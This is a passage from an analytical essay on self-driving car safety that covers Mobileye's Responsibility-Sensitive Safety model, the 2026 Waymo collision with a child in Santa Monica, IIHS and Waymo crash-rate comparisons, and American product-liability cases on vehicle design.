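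A car also has to detect something before it can keep a safe distance from it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that RSS cannot guarantee even its first rule if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had treated this as a separate problem, proposing that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect every object. Mobileye's safety methodology still separates failures of perception from failures of "driving policy", meaning the decisions a car makes about what it has detected. This is a sensible way to organise engineering work, but the public is exposed to both kinds of failure, and an RSS proof covers only the second.

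Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* defends its model, RSS, as a set of "reasonable worst-case assumptions", much like a human driver's, and invites outsiders to find situations that it can't handle. Intel paid for Koopman and colleagues' study, which is some evidence that the invitation was sincere. The stronger defence is that RSS, like the limits in IEEE 2846, states assumptions that every automated car has to make anyway, so outsiders can check them.

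Researchers have kept adapting RSS. In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's researchers changed how the car brakes so that RSS could assist human drivers. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their driving software on outside computers. Exchanging data with those computers delays the car's response, and in the worked example each extra tenth of a second adds about 3 metres to the safe gap.

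*ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS as "widely adopted" and its distances as deliberately conservative. To generate difficult tests, the researchers replaced those distances with the limits of what a car can physically do. They then looked for situations in which a car could have avoided a crash but the software under test did not. These tests count an avoidable crash as a failure regardless of who was at fault.

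Mobileye still relies on RSS. Its *MaaS and robotaxis at scale*, from June 2026, lists RSS as one of two safety frameworks for the company's robotaxis. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety* page, TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified Mobileye's approach to Level 4 safety in May. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that Mobileye plans to start its own American robotaxi service in 2027 with about 100 vehicles.

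### The child behind the parked van

Blame and avoidance come apart most clearly when somebody is hidden from view. A child steps out from behind a parked van, 8 metres in front of an automated car, and stays in its path. The car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If it was travelling at 8 metres a second (18 mph), it covers 4 metres before braking and 4 while braking, and just stops in time. If it was travelling at 12 metres a second (27 mph), it covers 6 metres before braking and has only 2 left:

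impact speed = √(12² − 2 × 8 × 2) ≈ 10.6 metres a second

It hits the child at about 24 mph, which can easily be fatal. Both speeds are lawful if the limit is 30.

The formal version of the fourth rule, about taking care where you cannot see far, is more lenient towards the faster car than the rule's plain wording suggests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a driver who assumed the worst about every hidden space could never pull out past a building, because a fast enough car might always be coming. They therefore let a car assume that hidden road users keep within reasonable speeds. In their example of a child behind a parked car, they conclude that an approaching car can assume a hidden pedestrian will not cut in. On that assumption, the faster car did nothing wrong.

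The limit on hidden road users' speed can vary with the place, however, and small changes to it matter a great deal. Suppose the car passes the van with a one-metre gap between them, and must be able to stop for any hidden child who would reach its path before it got there. Its highest permissible speed is then

speed = 2 × braking × (time the child takes to cross the gap − response time)

If the car can assume that hidden children move at no more than 1 metre a second, a child takes one second to cross the one-metre gap, and the car can drive at 8 metres a second. If it must allow for a child walking at 1.25 metres a second, its limit falls to 4.8 metres a second, or 11 mph. If it must allow for a gentle jog of 2 metres a second, no speed is low enough, because the child crosses the gap before the car starts braking. The car would have to move over to leave a two-metre gap, and could then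 drive at 8 metres a second again. Whether the faster car was "responsible" therefore depends on the top speed that somebody chose beforehand to assume for the child.

RSS makes a similar choice for pedestrians in plain view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car need only be able to stay outside a 50-centimetre radius around a pedestrian standing on a residential street. They assume that the pedestrian might start moving, but would notice the danger within half a second and then stop. Many adults would, but a child chasing a ball might never look up, and after accelerating at the same rate for one and a half seconds would be more than 2 metres from the starting point. The values are illustrative and a regulator could choose others, but Austrian law does not let drivers rely on children to respond like this at all.

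Courts would consider what the driver could have noticed. The faster car in this example reaches the child in about 0.7 seconds, so its operator could cite *Chan v Peters*, in which the driver had 0.6 seconds at a similar speed and was not negligent. But if boys had been playing on the pavement, as in *AB v Main*, the operator would probably be at fault, even though the distances and the injury were the same.

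Whether the faster car is safe by the unreasonable-risk standard depends on how often children step out on that street and how burdensome it would be to slow down. On a quiet road where this almost never happens, the car could be both blameless and safe, and still kill a child. Outside a school at half past eight, it would be neither blameless nor safe, even within the speed limit. It could also be blameless but unsafe. If a fleet passes a certain row of parked vans 10,000 times a day, and a child steps out too close for the faster cars to stop on one pass in 100,000, those cars will hit a child about every ten days. A court that held them only to a human driver's standard might still excuse each crash.

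Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can fairly reply that RSS is a minimum. They designed it as a limit for extreme cases and hoped that ordinary driving would rarely come near it, so a developer who adopts it can still program the car to pass parked vans more slowly. But RSS does not require the car to slow down once it is entitled to assume that nobody will run out.

Koopman and colleagues considered the same street in 2019. If cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to jump out, they wrote, "we'd have gridlock 24 hours a day". They suggested that a car should adjust its speed to the risk of a child appearing, which is low in the middle of the night, moderate when there are children nearby, and high when a ball has just rolled into the road. They added that new vehicles might begin by staying below 20 kilometres an hour (12 mph) in many situations, and go faster only where their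 developers had shown that it was safe. They only sketched this approach, leaving the mathematics of switching between levels of caution to later work, but it fills the gap in RSS because it makes the car slow down before anybody appears.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8.30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was driving away empty after dropping off a passenger at the school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), preliminary findings released on 3 March, draws on video from the car and a school camera. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked,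 but its front right hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the girl "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

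If the model is right, the benefit is real, because a car travelling at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. But The Robot Report noted that outsiders could not easily check the comparison, because Waymo had not released video of the crash. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, asked for the video in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), partly to find out what the girl had been doing before she emerged.

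Philip Koopman's objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* applies even if the figures are correct. He argues that Waymo's comparison starts too late, because it measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible and leaves out how a careful driver would have approached a school at drop-off time. He writes that a child emerging between stopped cars there is an ordinary event, "a Friday at school dropoff". He told Axios that a careful driver would have slowed down beforehand or taken another route. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

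One of the NTSB's preliminary findings, released after Koopman wrote, counts against part of his case. He contrasted a careful human with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit", but the Waymo was driving 8 mph below the limit. It may or may not have been driving slowly out of caution, since it had turned a corner shortly before the crash and had left a 15 mph school zone roughly two seconds before, about 40 feet back. The preliminary findings do not give its speed inside that zone.

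Waymo's own figures allow a rough check of how much a lower speed would have helped. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The Waymo's fell from 17² to about 6², so a car that began braking at the same point would have stopped before reaching her if its speed had been no more than

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, the car would probably have stopped in time. But the margin is thin, Waymo rounded its figures, and the girl was moving, so the car might still have hit her at that speed.

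The same arithmetic applies to Waymo's hypothetical human driver. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, a human who hit her at 14 mph rather than 6 mph would have responded about a quarter of a second later than the software. Even with that slower response, a human driving at 12 mph would also have stopped in time. Covering 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about five seconds longer, and the car had no passengers to delay. Koopman's argument therefore holds despite his mistake about the speed limit. The software very likely made the crash less severe than an attentive human at the same speed would have, but it could probably have prevented the crash by driving a little more slowly past a line of cars full of schoolchildren.

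Santa Monica police said preliminary information showed that the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Under RSS, an operator could argue that its car was entitled to assume nobody hidden would run out. But California's rule on relying on others does not protect drivers who should know that somebody may not take care, and the school, the time of day and the queue of cars were all plain to see. It would also be hard to put much blame on a nine-year-old.

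The federal investigations cover more than the car's reaction. NHTSA (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, to assess whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It is also examining how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

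Federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo vehicle making contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. In a separate investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query on 9 November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query reviews whether an earlier recall fixed a problem. Waymo has less room to dispute blame for these violations, because a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus has itself broken the law, whatever the children getting off the bus do.

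## What crash records show about dependence on others

A single crash like the one in Santa Monica shows how a car handled one child on one morning. To find out how far a vehicle's safety depends on other people, researchers have to compare its crashes over millions of miles with those of human drivers in the same places. Those crashes have two sources:

crashes = (conflicts the vehicle starts × share that end in a crash) + (conflicts others start × share it fails to avoid)

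The initiator is the road user whose action starts a conflict, and the responder is the one who has to react. Andrew Ng's request was meant to reduce the number of conflicts that other people start. A vehicle has little control over that number, but it can keep more of those conflicts from becoming crashes. If its safety depended wholly on others, crashes that others start would be just as common with an automated driving system (ADS) as with a human driver.

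Crash records rarely show which driver started a crash, but simple arithmetic gives a benchmark for crashes between two vehicles. If each such crash has one initiator and one responder, human drivers as a group are in each role equally often. An automated car that never started a crash, but coped with other drivers' mistakes no better than the average person, would then have half as many two-vehicle crashes per mile as human drivers do. If it has fewer than half, it must also be avoiding crashes that others would have caused. This is a simplification, because sometimes both drivers do something wrong.

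### The IIHS study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published an independent comparison by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). *Rise of the machines* covers crashes of Level 4 vehicles in the United States from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies must report these crashes to NHTSA, and each report includes a narrative that the company writes. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving the Level 4 vehicle, and those that were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris, which left 736 narratives to analyse.

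Figures for human drivers come from police reports, and people don't report every minor crash to the police. The researchers therefore read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, disregarding the cost of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes and counted all the maybes, which makes the automated vehicles look worse. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes with no human driver aboard.

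Waymo was the only company whose mileage allowed a comparison with human crash rates. Its cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 on non-motorway roads in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor to each crash. For the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, they answered "yes" for 5, "maybe" for 5 and "no" for 54. As a car gets better at not starting crashes, other road users start a larger share of those that remain, even if the car is also getting better at avoiding the crashes others start. The 54 "no" answers therefore don't show that other people are the problem or that the cars depend on them.

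Waymo's driverless cars had 51 police-reportable two-vehicle crashes, compared with about 141 expected at the human rate. If one driver starts each crash and the other responds, the average driver would be the responder in half of those 141, or about 70. So even if other drivers started all 51 of Waymo's crashes, its cars had roughly 28% fewer than the average driver has as a responder. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from 28% to 48% of the human rate, which only just excludes half.

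### Hitting and being hit from behind

Rear-end crashes are a more direct test, because the damage usually shows which vehicle ran into the other. Over 50 million miles, average human drivers would have rear-ended another vehicle about 22 times in two-vehicle crashes and been rear-ended about 22 times, since each such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% lower, and were rear-ended 13 times, a rate 40% lower.

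The 91% figure mostly reflects things the car controls, such as how closely it follows and how quickly it notices that traffic has stopped. The 40% figure, for being hit from behind, mostly reflects how following drivers behave. An automated car cannot make those drivers look up from their phones, but it can give them more time to react by braking earlier and more gently. The fall in this rate shows that being hit from behind does not depend wholly on the following driver.

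But the fall may be due to chance. With only 13 crashes, the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. That range still makes it unlikely that people hit Waymo's cars twice as often as they hit ordinary ones, the rate Koopman and Widen imagined for robotaxis.

The car in front may sometimes be partly at fault too. Teoh and colleagues thought the automated vehicle was or might have been the primary contributor in seven of the 53 police-reportable rear-end crashes across all the companies, with or without a safety driver. It was the striking vehicle in only three of the 53, so in at least four of the seven it was hit from behind.

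### Junctions and rear bumpers in Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a much larger, regularly updated comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. These figures include crashes regardless of fault. Counting only at-fault crashes would leave out most of the ones that show how well a car handles other people's mistakes.

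The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, sorted the crashes into eleven types, and compared each type with crashes of human-driven vehicles of the same kind, in the same places and on the same types of road. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

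The 2026 figures have the same pattern. This table shows injury crashes between vehicles over the 271.3 million miles. The third column is half of the second, roughly the number of crashes Waymo would have had if its cars had started none but responded like average drivers.

| Type of crash | Average human drivers | If Waymo started none but responded no better | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 404 | 202 | 15 |
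| Side by side, as in lane changes | 68 | 34 | 12 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 85 | 88 |

The intersection figures are very strong evidence that a car can protect itself from other people's mistakes. Even if other drivers started all 15 of Waymo's crashes, average human drivers would have had far more as responders, and Waymo's total is 93% lower. The figures for airbag crashes are nearly as good, at 12 for Waymo against 241 for human drivers. If human drivers were responders in half of those 241, or about 120, their crash rate would have to be a tenth of Waymo's estimate for the difference to disappear. Waymo's cars may also avoid some trouble by taking easier routes, but the company controls that too.

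*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024, covering all American operators, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. When two vehicles going straight on crossing roads collided, automated vehicles were stationary at impact 20% of the time and human-driven ones 0.4% of the time. In same-direction sideswipes, the figures were 65% and 6%. Stopping is often the best a vehicle can do in response to another road user, although where it stops can also make a collision more likely.

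The front-to-rear figures are much less impressive. Waymo's cars had 88 injury crashes of this type, 48% below the human figure. A car that never hit anyone from behind but was hit as often as human-driven cars would show almost the same reduction. Waymo's cars were probably the striking vehicle in some of the 88. In the IIHS data, they were the striking vehicle in 2 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. If the same share applies here, other drivers hit them in about 76 crashes, 10% fewer than the 85 in which a human-driven car would have been struck.

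Even that 10% depends on a correction for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. About a third go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury figures to include them. Without this correction, the human figure for being hit from behind would fall from 85 to about 57, and Waymo's cars would seem to get hit a third more often than ordinary cars. Some correction is fair, because a robotaxi company has to report every alleged injury. But no one knows whether the national estimate of unreported crashes suits these cities or this kind of crash. The correction matters much less for overall injuries, where removing it would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%.

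Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, mainly because other types of crash have fallen so much. In rear-end crashes, though, the safety of Waymo's passengers still seems to depend largely on the driver behind.

### People on foot and on bicycles

A similar calculation works for pedestrians, though there is no reason to assume that each side starts half of the crashes. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while average drivers would have had about 93. If Waymo's cars started none of these crashes but were no better than average drivers at avoiding people who step out in front of them, pedestrians would have to start only about one in thirteen of the crashes that injure them, which is hard to believe. The cars must therefore be avoiding many of the people whose behaviour Ng wanted to change, those who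 walk into their path, sometimes unlawfully.

The IIHS study has too few cases to confirm this. It counted one pedestrian crash where human drivers would have had about four, and three cyclist crashes where they would have had two or three. Most of the favorable evidence for people outside vehicles comes from Waymo's own analysis. Outsiders can check that analysis because Waymo publishes its mileage, its benchmarks and the federal report number of each crash.

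### Reconstructed deaths in Chandler

The average driver is fairly easy to outperform, because the average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone when somebody else made a mistake. Waymo had already tried a different approach, testing its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes.

Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes 91 simulations based on reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In each simulation, Waymo's system replaced one of the human drivers. In 52 of them it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and it avoided every crash by keeping to the speed limit, stopping at red lights and giving way. This is a weak test because software that obeys the law does not start such conflicts.

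The other 39 simulations put the system in the responder's place, facing the same dangerous driving that had led to a death. It avoided 32 of the crashes and made 4 less severe. In one simulation, it approached a green light while a speeding car came from the side. It predicted that the driver would run the red light and slowed down until the car had passed. Courts expect this of a driver who has reason to stop relying on others. The remaining 3 crashes were unchanged, and in each, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind while it was stopped or moving at a constant speed.

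A later study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), compared the system with a model of an attentive human, which Waymo calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The study distinguished between staying out of conflicts and avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun, and tested only the latter. It used 16 conflicts started by another road user in the Chandler crashes, leaving out crashes in which the other vehicle came from behind.

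Waymo's system prevented 12 of the 16 collisions. The attentive driver prevented 10 and made five of the other six less severe. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the attentive driver by 84%. The system prevented only two more collisions, but it left less than half as much injury risk, and it did better on injury risk in every case.

Another road user started all 16 conflicts, which came from fatal crashes, but the model driver, who was sober and watching the road, would have prevented 10 of those crashes. The four collisions that Waymo's system failed to prevent show that even a very quick responder sometimes depends on the initiator to avoid a collision, though it may be able to make the impact less severe.

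Koopman's objection to Waymo's claim about the Santa Monica crash applies here too, because the model driver enters each conflict at the same speed and in the same position as the automated car. Waymo also ran these simulations on its own software, and the results depend on how accurately its engineers reconstructed each person's actions.

### Two crashes that other drivers began in 2026

At 5.44 a.m. on 26 July, a car crossed into the opposite lane of Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles and hit a Waymo robotaxi. Waymo said the driver had just struck a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that the critically injured woman went to hospital and four other people complained of pain. Police were still investigating the cause.

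If Waymo's account is right, the robotaxi may have had very little time to react, as in the earlier example of an oncoming driver who swerves. Waymo counts secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision, separately. Up to June, its robotaxis had 23 secondary crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 55, so some of these crashes seem avoidable too.

In the other crash, in Denver in August, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). The Waymo car was right to yield, and it was hit as a result. IIHS would count this as a rear-end crash rather than a pedestrian crash because neither vehicle hit the pedestrian.

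A company could reduce rear-end crashes by making its cars yield to pedestrians less readily, but that would make pedestrians less safe. A safety assessment that counts how often other vehicles hit a car from behind should therefore also count how often the car hits pedestrians.

Automated cars are often stationary when a crash occurs. In 28 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable driverless crashes, the car had stopped before the impact.

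### How far to trust the figures

The IIHS result is much weaker in San Francisco, where Waymo's crash rate was 35% below the human rate. A car that never caused a crash could achieve about the same reduction even if it were no better than average at avoiding other people's mistakes. Waymo, however, reports 90% fewer injury crashes there.

Most of the disagreement is about the crash rate for human drivers. IIHS used the whole urban area around the bay, including Oakland, and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, corrects for unreported crashes, and gets 6.71. The correction raises the human figure by only about half, so it accounts for less than a third of the fivefold difference.

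Most of the rest presumably reflects the greater number of crashes on dense city streets. Waymo's weighting seems fairer for a fleet that mostly drives in the city itself, but the size of Waymo's advantage there depends heavily on that weighting.

In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% or 4% higher than the human rate. That finding is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

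### Empty cars, few deaths and company-written reports

In the IIHS comparison, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has criticised Waymo's claims on this ground. Empty cars do explain part of the difference in injury rates. Jang found that people were injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven vehicles. Counting only crashes with somebody in the automated vehicle raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap.

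Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in a crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed are down 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the improvement. Empty seats also have little effect on the evidence from intersections, since the same pattern appears in the airbag figures.

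The records contain too few deaths to support any conclusion about fatal crashes. IIHS found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles it examined, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet with the same risk as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo says it still lacks the mileage to compare deaths separately. Even its 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58.

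Companies also write the narratives that researchers rely on, and their wording can mislead. Jang used a language model to classify the narratives and told it to ignore fault. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end analysis.

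Teoh and colleagues read the narratives themselves, so they may have adopted some of the same framing, particularly in deciding who was the primary contributor. Their crash count seems more reliable, because the federal reports mention police involvement in about 180 of the 736, close to the 159 the researchers counted.

Waymo also chooses where its cars go. During the IIHS study they did not carry passengers on motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Newer cars might also explain part of the difference, as Koopman and Widen warned, but probably not much. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its bodily injury claims were 92% below those for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% below those for recent models.

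Teoh and colleagues caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a deployment "safe". Koopman and Widen make a similar argument about positive risk balance.

### Other operators

Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for Waymo's main competitors. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Without mileage, outsiders can't tell whether a given number of crashes is high or low. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

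Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data. Teoh and colleagues thought its car was or might have been the primary contributor in 9 of them, or 22%, compared with 16% for Waymo. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Amazon's Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes, including those with a safety driver aboard.

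Jang's method doesn't require mileage data because it compares types of crash with one another. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle struck them. Excluding Waymo, the figure is about once for every seven, though the data are also consistent with anything from never to almost once for every two. So other companies' driverless cars also seem to be hit from behind more often than they hit others. But the ratio cannot show how often they crash, because an operator whose cars hit others four times as often as Waymo's, and were hit four times as often, would have the same ratio.

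## The comparison with ordinary cars and knives

Waymo's cars have the best published record, but they still have crashes that other people cause. A defender of the industry can reply that ordinary products such as knives and cars are also sold as safe, although people die every year when somebody misuses them. People blame whoever misused the knife, and shops go on selling knives. On this view, an automated vehicle that works as its makers intended is not unsafe just because people misbehave around it.

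The reasoning about knives is sound, because a product can be dangerous without being defective. Paul Glover told a Canadian parliamentary health committee that knives "are meant to be sharp", and that nobody would call them dangerous for that reason alone (openparliament.ca). The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, gives a similar example (quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong). Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous "merely because it will make some people drunk", but whiskey with fuel oil in it is.

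An ordinary car, like an automated one, will hit somebody who steps out a metre in front of it. If the ordinary car still counts as safe, it seems inconsistent to say that an automated car that reacts faster does not.

### Who can prevent the injury

The three products differ in who controls the danger and who agreed to it:

| | Kitchen knife | Ordinary car | Automated taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the risk at the moment of use | The person holding it | The driver and, in part, people nearby | The driving system and, in part, people nearby |
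| Who chose to accept it | The user | The driver and passengers | The operator and any passengers |
| Who benefits | The user | The driver and passengers | The operator and passengers, and others if it drives better than people do |
| Whom the authorities can train or license | The user, though cooks need no licence | The driver | The operator and its system |
| Who gets hurt | Usually the user, except in an attack | People in the car, in other vehicles and on foot | The same groups, or only outsiders if the taxi is empty |

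The person hurt in a kitchen accident is usually the one who could have prevented it. The cook chose the knife, benefits from its sharpness and can learn to hold it properly. Glover added that consumers need enough information to use a product as intended. A knife-maker can provide this in a leaflet, but a taxi company cannot reach strangers on the pavement that way.

Stabbings are different because the victim never chose the risk. But the person who misbehaves is still the one holding the knife, and the authorities prosecute that person rather than asking the public to behave considerately around knives.

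Applied properly, the comparison with knives puts the burden of care on the operator of an automated taxi. The taxi has no user who drives it, so the nearest equivalent to the cook is the operator, which decides where the taxi goes, how fast it may travel and which software it runs. If a knife is safe as long as its user handles it carefully, then an automated taxi is safe as long as its operator handles it carefully. A pedestrian is more like someone standing near the cook. A cook who walks through a crowded kitchen with the blade pointing forward can't put all the blame on a colleague who steps back without looking, because people in kitchens often do that.

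Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, make a related criticism of Andrew Ng's request that people be lawful and considerate. Companies have often blamed the user when a product hurts somebody. Borenstein and colleagues argue that when no human is operating the vehicle, such requests transfer the user's traditional role, and the blame, to the pedestrian. They also object that companies are running a large experiment on public roads without anything close to informed consent from road users.

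The objection about consent applies to ordinary cars as well. *The Automobile Manufacturer's Liability to Pedestrians for Exterior Design*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, reports that 10,600 of the 54,700 people who died in American traffic accidents in 1971 were pedestrians. That is about 19%, the same share as in Koopman's figures for 2022. Ordinary cars have killed large numbers of strangers for generations without their consent. Lack of consent therefore distinguishes both ordinary cars and automated taxis from knives, but not from each other.

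The important difference is that the maker of an ordinary car supplies only the car, while the maker of an ADS also supplies the driving. A dealer who calls an ordinary car safe means roughly that the brakes and steering work and that it protects people reasonably well in a crash. The dealer makes no promise about how the car will be driven near a child on the kerb, because that is up to the driver, whom the state tests, licenses and sometimes bans. An ADS should therefore be compared with an ordinary car and its driver together, and a learner who could drive safely only when nobody stepped off the pavement would not get a licence.

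### How courts stopped excusing ordinary cars

American carmakers once had a defence much like the comparison with knives. The Seventh Circuit's *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966) concerned Roy Evans, who was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit its left side. The side collapsed onto him and killed him. His widow argued that the car's X-shaped frame lacked the side rails that other makers fitted, and that General Motors should have foreseen such a crash.

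Two of the three judges on this federal appeals court ruled against her. They wrote that a car's intended purpose "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects", even if the manufacturer can foresee them. They added that General Motors also knew people sometimes drive into water, but nobody suggested that it had to equip its cars with pontoons. On this reasoning, a car was safe if it was fit for ordinary driving, and the maker was not responsible for what happened when somebody drove into it.

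The third judge, Roger Kiley, replied that the court had to decide the case "in the context of traffic realities", which at the time included more than 45,000 deaths a year. He thought a manufacturer owed buyers reasonable protection against foreseeable accidents that they could not avoid by driving carefully.

Two years later, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took a similar view in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair, whose solid steering shaft ran from just ahead of the front tyres to a point directly in front of the driver. A head-on collision drove the steering mechanism back into his head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to make a car safer for its occupants in a crash.

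The court called that reading of "intended use" much too narrow and unrealistic. It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time involved in a crash that injured or killed somebody. Collisions "with or without fault of the user" were therefore foreseeable and "statistically inevitable", and a manufacturer had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. The judges answered the argument about pontoons by agreeing that manufacturers did not have to build an accident-proof car, "or even one that floats on water".

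They also limited the manufacturer's liability to the injuries its design added. If a crash would have broken the driver's arm anyway, and a badly designed steering shaft also fractured his skull, the manufacturer pays only for the skull fracture. A court can therefore hold a company liable for its design without finding that it caused the crash. The rule also suits a case like Tempe, where braking as soon as the software registered the emergency would have roughly halved the impact speed.

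Larsen was inside the car, so his case left some doubt about people outside it. In the Eighth Circuit case *Passwaters v. General Motors Corporation* (1972), Susan Passwaters was riding on the back of a motorcycle in Iowa when an overtaking Buick touched its handlebar. The accident left her leg hanging by soft tissue. She claimed that the collision had thrown it into the car's rear wheel, where two decorative blades stuck out about three inches from the base of the hubcap. The blades turned more than nine times a second at 40 miles an hour.

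The judges sent the case back for a new trial. They held that manufacturers must avoid designs that could foreseeably cause or worsen serious injury to "users of the highway", and noted how common pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are. The precaution here would have cost nothing, since the blades were only decorative. Changing the basic shape of a car costs more, and makers have faced less pressure to do it. Streetsblog SF's commentary *Bringing auto safety standards into the 21st century* (2013) argued that the technology of the previous decade had made even an ordinary saloon's front end unreasonably dangerous to pedestrians.

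Judges' views on children and parked vehicles also changed. In *Hatch v. Ford*, a 1958 case reproduced by FindLaw, a California court found no duty to make a parked car safe for a six-year-old who walked into its radiator ornament. The judges worried that such a duty would extend to headlights and every other part a child might fall against. In *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc*, a 1973 case, a child had been hurt by a vent on the bodywork of a bus. The judges thought the company could foresee that its buses would often be parked where children were playing.

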